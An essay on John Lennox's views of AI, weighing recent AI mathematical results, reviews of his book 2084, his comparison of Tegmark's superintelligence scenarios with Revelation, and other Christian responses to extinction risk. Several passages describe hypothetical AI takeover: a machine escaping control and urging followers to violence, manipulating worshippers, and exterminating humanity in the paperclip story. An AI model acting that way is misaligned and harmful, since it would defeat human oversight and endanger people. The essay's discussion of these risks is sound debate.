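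A mathematical result from four months later shows how far the technology had come. Waves can pile up very strongly at particular places, but in 1991 Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which says that the most extreme focusing happens only briefly. Three mathematicians proved this in two dimensions in 2019. On 18 October 2026 OpenAI obtained a proof for every dimension from its models, and the next day it had a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each logical step. The Chinese journalist 杨 (2026) reported in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* that the key to the proof was a newly constructed auxiliary equation. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how little room a needle needs to point in every direction, which people had proved in three dimensions only the year before.

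This proof is hard to fit into Lennox's picture of narrow AI. His X-ray system compares a new image with a million that doctors have already labelled. Here no expert had labelled the answer, because the problem was a famous open one and no expert knew how to solve it. The models drew on what human mathematicians had written, as any student does, but the proof was not there to copy. The intelligence in it could not simply have been the programmers' own either, because they had not solved the problem.

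The breadth of OpenAI's mathematical results makes it hard to maintain that a machine for proving theorems does only one thing. On 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics, out of about 4,000 it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were full solutions and that each result took on average about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Most were general proofs, and only 78 were counterexamples, which a machine might find by trying a great many cases. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* covers a similar spread, from high-dimensional geometry to lattice cryptography. Outside mathematics, ChatGPT had drafted a film scene for Lennox that February.

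Some of his earlier statements about the limits of AI are therefore outdated. In 2023 he said that ChatGPT was impressive "when it doesn't have to be creative", which was reasonable for the version he was discussing. The 2020 book says that AI systems fundamentally lack the human ability to reason about "objects and processes that exist only in our minds". Waves in nine dimensions are a clear example of such an object. Machines can now make scientific discoveries, which Deep Blue could not do.

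This does not mean that AGI in Lennox's sense has been achieved. The model produced nothing publishable on more than nine in ten of the problems OpenAI gave it, and proving theorems is not the same as running a company or raising a child. No superintelligence that exceeds us in every respect exists yet, and uploading a mind onto silicon remains as speculative as he says. He would have a strong case if he had called only those two ideas a "pipe dream", but the phrase was already out of date as a description of machines with broad intellectual ability when he used it.

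The proof does not show whether the system that produced it is conscious, because Lean checks only whether each step follows from the ones before. Strictly speaking, the proof does not refute Penrose's argument either, because a theorem with a proof that a computer can check is not one of the truths that Gödel showed the rules cannot prove. But the proof weakens the claim that capability depends on consciousness. If Lennox is right that these systems have no experience, then research mathematics does not require any. If he is wrong, then people have built consciousness without understanding it. Either way, our ignorance about consciousness is a poor reason to expect machines to remain less capable than we are.

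### How reviewers judged his treatment of AGI

Most of the reviewers are Christians who like the book, and they tend to prefer its philosophy to its account of the technology. Gollmer (2026), in *Review of John C. Lennox’s Book 2084 and the AI Revolution*, accepts without argument that AI runs on algorithms and that algorithms cannot have qualia, the felt qualities of experience, and concludes that AI will never replace humans. Parker thought the scientific descriptions were fairly high-level but a good starting point, and that the best parts were in the discussion of transhumanism. Winyard said Lennox skips many details to get to his main interest, the theology of the later chapters.

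The book blog Life Is Story liked Lennox's first edition less, giving it two and a half stars. Its reviewer found Lennox most helpful when he reported what the technology does and where experts think it is going. The reviewer thought the rest relied too heavily on Harari and on Dan Brown's novel *Origin*, to which Lennox gives a whole chapter, and did not add up to "a cohesive, standalone critique" of AI. That seems fair, because Brown and Harari are easy to argue with about God and human nature, but refuting them would not show whether machines will become dangerous.

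Nathan Barczi, a pastor with doctorates from Nottingham and MIT, wrote the most searching criticism, in a review for the Center for Pastor Theologians. He noted that Lennox, in the 2024 edition, often criticises technologists for claiming that AI handles information better than people do. Barczi wrote that this leaves open the possibility that further progress will close the gap, and that if we judge consciousness only by outward performance, we may one day have to accept that an AI is sentient. He wanted Lennox to explain what it means to bear the image of God in terms that don't depend on what a person can do. After the autumn of 2026, such an explanation looks safer for Lennox to defend.

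## How does Lennox fit the warnings into a Christian view of the future?

Lennox thinks the Bible describes both the ambition to build a godlike intelligence and where that ambition leads. He joins four texts from different centuries into one story in which people try to become gods, a world ruler claims to be God, and Christ returns to destroy the ruler.

### From Eden to the mark of the beast

Lennox's account starts in Genesis 3. God has forbidden the first man and woman to eat from one tree in the garden of Eden, but a serpent promises that if they eat, they will be like God, knowing good and evil. They eat, and God expels them. Lennox calls the promise a half-truth. He told CrossExamined that the lie behind it, that God wants to hold humanity back, is still with us. He sees the same wish to be like God in the Tower of Babel, in the worship of Babylonian and Roman emperors, and in Yuval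 Noah Harari's bestseller *Homo Deus*, which describes a project to conquer death and turn humans into gods with a small g.

In Daniel 7, a Jewish exile in Babylon dreams of four beasts that climb out of the sea and represent kingdoms. The last beast has ten horns, and a small horn with human eyes and a boastful mouth grows among them. It represents a king who oppresses God's people. God then judges the beasts and gives an everlasting kingdom to "one like a son of man", who comes with the clouds. Most critical scholars think the small horn represents Antiochus IV, a Greek king who persecuted the Jews in the 160s BC. Lennox reads the beasts as a series that continues through history to a final world ruler. He also notes that Jesus applied the "son of man" vision to himself at his trial.

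The third text, 2 Thessalonians 2, comes from a letter to Christians in northern Greece who were confused about whether Christ had already returned. Paul tells them that a "man of lawlessness" must come first. This man will sit in God's temple and proclaim himself God, and Jesus will kill him with the breath of his mouth. Lennox considers this text the key to the others because Paul writes plainly, without images such as beasts and horns. He says the lawlessness is spiritual, so such a ruler might enforce civil law rigorously. Paul adds that the "mystery of lawlessness" is already at work, which Lennox takes as advice to watch one's own culture for attempts to turn humans into gods.

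Revelation 13 has two beasts, which Lennox prefers to call monsters. The first comes from the sea, and the dragon, Satan, gives it authority over every nation. The second, often called the false prophet, comes from the land and has people make an image of the first. The image speaks, and those who refuse to worship it die. Everyone must also take a mark on the right hand or the forehead, and nobody can buy or sell without it. The mark is the first beast's name or its number, 666.

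Lennox reads the seven-headed animal in Revelation as a metaphor, and he follows C. S. Lewis in saying that a metaphor always stands for something real. A person with a broken heart, for example, has a physically healthy heart but real grief. Lennox accepts that John wrote Revelation for seven churches in what is now Turkey, and that the book contains principles for every age. But he also holds a futurist reading, the view that much of Revelation describes events still to come. In the February 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, he credited the Cambridge chemist R. E. D. Clark with the argument that if the prophecy is real prediction and Christ has not yet returned, some of it may concern our own time. On that argument, it is reasonable to ask whether our technology helps to explain the prophecy.

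### Tegmark's bracelet

Lennox's main point of comparison is Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, which describes a range of futures with a superintelligence. Lennox described several of them to Mind Matters in 2020. The machine might rule as a benevolent dictator, or behave almost like a god who makes people happier. Humans might keep control of it and use the wealth it creates for good or ill. It might decide that humans are a threat and get rid of them, or it might keep a few as pets. Lennox noted that the machine plays the part of God in many of these futures, and that Tegmark does not say which future he prefers.

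One of the futures reminded Lennox strongly of Revelation. As he retold it in 2026, an AI that arises out of Amazon takes control of the world's economy and issues everyone with a security bracelet that does everything an Apple Watch does and records where people go and what they say. A central government can also order the bracelet to inject a lethal toxin into anyone who breaks the rules. Lennox said this was "exactly what Revelation is talking about", then softened the claim to one that was at least reasonable. His 2025 book adds a similar idea of Harari's, which *Communism, Tyranny and Our AI Future* (Muehlenberg, 2025) quotes. North Korea might make its citizens wear a bracelet that tracks their blood pressure and brain activity, so that the state can tell how they feel when they see a picture of Kim Jong Un.

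The likeness is real, but "exactly" is too strong. Tegmark's bracelet and John's mark both belong to a worldwide government that puts something on people's bodies and kills dissenters. But the mark shows whom people worship and lets them buy and sell, and it doesn't collect information. Tegmark's bracelet is used to monitor and kill people, without requiring them to worship anything. Harari's bracelet is closer to Revelation because it would test devotion to a leader. Some of the overlap is also to be expected in any story about total tyranny, since a tyrant has to identify his subjects, reward the loyal ones and punish the rest.

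### If Tegmark, why not Revelation?

Lennox bases an argument from consistency on this likeness. He put it modestly in 2020, telling CrossExamined that if serious thinkers take Tegmark's scenarios seriously, we should have another look at the one in the Bible. He later became more insistent. Evangelicals Now's *AI 'scarily parallels Biblical prophecy'* (2025) quotes an article in *The Times* in which he asked whether people who heed scientists' warnings about AI should not also heed biblical predictions "that become more realistic by the day". Muehlenberg's *Lennox On AI and the End of All Things* reports that in the 2025 book Lennox calls it "rather odd and inconsistent" to accept Tegmark's and Harari's scenarios while dismissing Revelation as fantasy like Harry Potter.

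This is a good reason to read Revelation before dismissing it, but not much of a reason to believe it. Tegmark argues from how technology works, so a critic can ask whether a machine could take over an economy, or whether governments would stop it in time. If one of the steps fails, the scenario loses support. A prophecy's credibility depends on the authority of whoever gave it, so someone can consistently find Tegmark's scenario plausible without believing Revelation.

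Readers can take Tegmark seriously by accepting that one of his many futures might happen, but accepting Revelation as Lennox reads it means believing that a single outcome will happen. Lennox himself does not have much confidence in Tegmark, whom he described to Mind Matters as "guilty of a bit of hype", so his argument is aimed at people who trust Tegmark more than he does.

Lennox answers the objection about different grounds by arguing that his are better. He told Mind Matters that Christianity has a strong evidence base for the resurrection, while science fiction about AGI has nothing comparable. He still argues this way. Mbah reports in *John Lennox says there is enough evidence to take Christianity seriously* that Lennox told the agnostic YouTuber Joe Folley that the historical evidence for the resurrection gives sceptics enough reason to explore whether Jesus's promises hold true.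 If Jesus rose from the dead, there is some reason to trust his promise to return, which is the main theme of Revelation.

That reply gives the prophecy a basis independent of Tegmark's scenario, but it also makes the scenario almost unnecessary. Readers convinced by the resurrection don't need the scenario, and its resemblance to the prophecy does little to persuade anyone else. Even readers who accept the resurrection must still be persuaded that John was describing the distant future, and many Christians do not think he was.

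Lennox also asks how Revelation "turns out to be so prescient". One answer is that John could already see much of what he described. Roman emperors accepted worship, and Lennox says that Christians died for refusing it. Later generations found equally good matches in their own times. According to Seen & Unseen, a Christian magazine, Britain's ruling elite cast Napoleon as the Antichrist. A writer for USC Dornsife, a college of the University of Southern California, remembers American preachers warning about the mark of the beast, and films of the 1970s and '80s showing secret police and global control. If a prophecy seems to fit Napoleon, the Cold War and AI, its fit with AI is weak evidence of prescience.

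Lennox answers that the monster has appeared many times in different forms and that these appearances lead to a climax. That would explain the earlier matches, but it also means that no mistaken identification can count against his reading. His claim that total economic control has become practical is more convincing, and a reader can accept it without believing in prophecy. A modern government could come close to checking every purchase its people make, which no Roman emperor could do.

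Lennox also cites a conversation with a world-famous technologist who "has been talking about the Apocalypse". The man agreed that technology was heading towards a totalitarian world state and that Scripture appeared to describe something similar. Lennox did not name him, but the description fits Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and Palantir. Lennox says the technologist had a biblical background, so his agreement is not independent confirmation.

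### From a suggestion to a forecast

In July 2020 the CrossExamined host asked Lennox whether AGI could be related to the image of the beast. Lennox replied that he mentioned it "so that people can think about it" and did not claim to understand it all. His 2025 book on Revelation goes much further. Its page on his website warns that future AI could deceive billions of people, as Scripture foretold. OCMS's *Who Is, Who Was, and Who Is to Come*, about a chapel sermon he gave on Revelation, says the book argues for taking seriously the possibility that a supernatural power opposed to God is using technology.

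In the passages Muehlenberg quotes, Lennox expects deception to come first. Deepfakes make lying easier, and global networks can carry a ruler's propaganda everywhere. He expects worship to follow, because some AI systems already seem to have qualities that people associate with gods. They do not die, appear to know everything, and can give advice or write "scriptures" on request. Lennox predicts that the world "will end up worshipping an intelligent machine" and that the machine will enslave it. But he finds it most terrifying that "a single human despot" will finally control the world.

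Lennox sees two dangers in a machine that people worship. The people who control it could manipulate its worshippers, or it could escape control and ask its followers to commit violence. He thinks a powerful AI would have far more power over its followers than sect leaders have over theirs. This is a religious version of Hinton's fear of a persuasive machine. Lennox also writes that the machine would need only electricity and would have no desires like ours, but would still seek worshippers as Facebook seeks followers. The harm he describes therefore does not depend on the machine having feelings.

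The escaped machine is hard to reconcile with the human despot, because he doesn't really rule the world if nobody can control the system. The two might fit together if the despot were himself a technologically enhanced human, or if the machine escaped only for a time. Lennox leaves room for such possibilities by saying that he cannot be dogmatic about the precise technology. In 2026 he warned that people who try to "pin everything down" have done much to stop others taking Revelation seriously. But he is confident about the worship and the worldwide ruler, the parts that a sceptic would find hardest to accept.

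Lennox also suggests that headlines calling AI the Frankenstein's monster of our generation could "indoctrinate the public" and prepare people to accept the monster of Revelation. Frightening headlines seem at least as likely to make people resist that monster.

### Death, sin and a colony on Mars

Lennox says that transhumanists who hope to defeat death are "just too late". He told CrossExamined that a superintelligent human, Jesus Christ, already exists and has overcome death. In the 2024 edition of *2084*, which Muehlenberg's *John Lennox on AI* quotes, he writes that believers will be "gloriously 'upgraded'" when Christ returns. He often contrasts the transhumanist desire for humans to become gods with the Christian belief that God became human.

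Lennox accepts some improvements to the body. He wears glasses, and told Mind Matters that he would be grateful for a hearing aid if he needed one. But he objects to genetic changes that pass to all later generations. In this he follows C. S. Lewis, who feared that the people born afterwards would be artefacts designed by scientists.

His other answer concerns sin. He says Hitler's Germany and Stalin's Russia both tried to re-engineer human beings, and the result was a bloodbath for millions. Christian Today's *Diary of a CEO’s Steven Bartlett and John Lennox discuss AI* quotes him as saying in 2026 that transhumanists "will not face the sin problem". A reader who doesn't believe in sin can still accept much of this, because a technology that makes flawed people more powerful also makes their flaws more dangerous. The argument is a good one against expecting paradise but weaker against limited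 progress, since doctors eradicated smallpox without changing human nature.

If the promise of resurrection is true, death is not the end for believers, and they should fear it somewhat less. But the promise doesn't make a dangerous AI system any safer, and believers have as much reason as anyone else to protect the people such a system might kill.

In the 2024 book, Lennox also discusses Elon Musk's wish to colonise Mars as a "life insurance" policy for humanity. He treats it as part of longtermism, which he compares with the Nazi attempt to breed Aryan supermen and the Soviet attempt to create a "New Man". The comparison is harsher than his complaint that longtermists neglect the poor. It is also unfair to the Mars plan, since wanting to keep humanity alive does not imply wanting to replace it with a superior type. A better objection is that a colony might help after an asteroid strike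 but would give little protection from a superintelligence, which could reach Mars too.

Longtermists would reject the comparison with the Nazis. They give moral weight to future people, whoever they turn out to be, and do not need an ideal of the new man. The Nazis murdered living people for a racial fantasy, while longtermists mostly try to prevent pandemics, wars and AI disasters that would also kill people alive today. But Lennox has identified a real danger, because anyone who counts trillions of possible future lives can make almost any present sacrifice look small. Many longtermists answer that no future benefit justifies violating the rights of the living, and the view is much safer if its followers hold to that.

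### Does his view leave room for extinction?

Lennox does not seem to have said whether AI could kill everyone. He had a chance to in February 2026, when he retold the story of an AI that is asked to make paperclips and destroys humanity while turning the universe into a paperclip factory. He said there was "a serious aspect to that" and then discussed scientists who fear losing control of AI, but he did not add that God would prevent such a disaster.

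His futurist reading nevertheless implies that AI cannot exterminate humanity before Christ returns. He expects the world to worship a ruler, and then Christ to return, when "every eye shall see him". People must be alive for both events. Lennox also says that Christ's return will end only history as we know it, and that a new heaven and a new earth will follow and last for ever. His reading rules out permanent tyranny too, because the beast in Revelation 13 has authority for only 42 months. If this inference is right, Lennox's view excludes existential risk altogether.

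This guarantee does not exclude catastrophe. In Revelation 9, a third of humanity dies in one series of plagues. A Christian who shares Lennox's view therefore still has strong reasons to want safe AI, and Lennox himself does not treat the guarantee as a reason for complacency. Someone less certain of the futurist reading has a further reason, because the guarantee depends on that reading being correct.

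Other Christians state the assurance more openly. The Christian Post's opinion piece *AI will not have the final word over humanity* (2026) says that Jesus Christ will have the final word. The New Testament scholar N. T. Wright offers similar comfort without a timetable. In The Christian Post's *NT Wright warns of AI dangers* (2026), he says that God limits the damage sinful people can do to the world. Such a limit could still allow a great deal of harm.

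### Other Christian responses

Wright was answering a podcast listener in Washington who feared that superintelligence threatened humanity's existence. He compared her fear with the dread of nuclear war in the 1950s and said that the great powers had agreed to prevent one. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because preventing war took effort. When his co-host asked whether the Antichrist could be an algorithm, Wright called this "a very American question". He linked it with dispensationalism, a way of dividing biblical history into eras that often goes with detailed predictions of the end, and said that Britain had almost none of it. But Lennox, who comes from Northern Ireland and works in Oxford, shows that people outside America are interested in the subject too. Wright himself worried that people might surrender to machines the responsibility God gave them for the world.

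In *AI and Recent Antichrist Speculation*, the theologian Kim Riddlebarger criticises Lennox and Thiel together, pointing out that the word "antichrist" never appears in Revelation. It comes from the letters of John, where it means anyone who denies that Jesus is the Christ, and John writes that many antichrists had already come. This counts against the popular picture of one mysterious villain, but less against Lennox, who also says there are many antichrists and bases his account of a final ruler on 2 Thessalonians. Riddlebarger rejects the dispensational reading but, as a small-government conservative, has some sympathy with its followers' fear that the state will use AI to restrict liberty.

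Thiel applies the same prophecies differently from Lennox. *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes his theory that the Antichrist is a regulator of technology and the climate. The Week's *Religion* reports that he calls critics of AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist". Lennox criticises AI and wants governments to regulate it. Both men fear a totalitarian world state, but Thiel fears that regulators will create it, while Lennox fears that AI will give it the means of control. They cannot settle that dispute from Revelation, because the answer depends on what regulation and AI would do.

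Extinction became a more pressing question for British Christians in September 2026, after a leading researcher at Anthropic said there was a more than ten per cent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. In Evangelicals Now's *AI takeover*, Christian scientists and thinkers disagreed about how seriously to take such predictions. Gavin Merrifield, who leads Christians in Science, was cynical about AI companies calling for caution just as their share prices looked shaky, though he agreed that AI "potentially endangers much". His suspicion of the companies may be fair, but he also noted that people outside them had been urging caution for years.

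David Watts, a biophysicist, went further and called the belief that superintelligence is inevitable a myth based on materialism. He argued that machines could replace humanity only through robots, which need electricity, whereas humans lived without it for millennia. But far fewer people were alive then, and today's cities depend on electricity for water and food. An AI system could also cause mass death without robots if it helped someone make a biological weapon, a danger that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discusses in the essay that the same article describes.

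David Wilkinson, an astrophysicist and minister, and Mike Jackson, a Baptist minister, both cited the Tower of Babel. Wilkinson sees it as a story of people using technology to seek fame, fortune and a security that leaves God out, and he advised caution amid hype from both utopians and people predicting Armageddon. John Wyatt, who had praised Lennox's book on Revelation as a "compelling and detailed interpretation", thought that talk of human extinction "seems overblown". But he had little doubt that powerful AI agents could do catastrophic damage to computer systems, especially in the hands of evil people.
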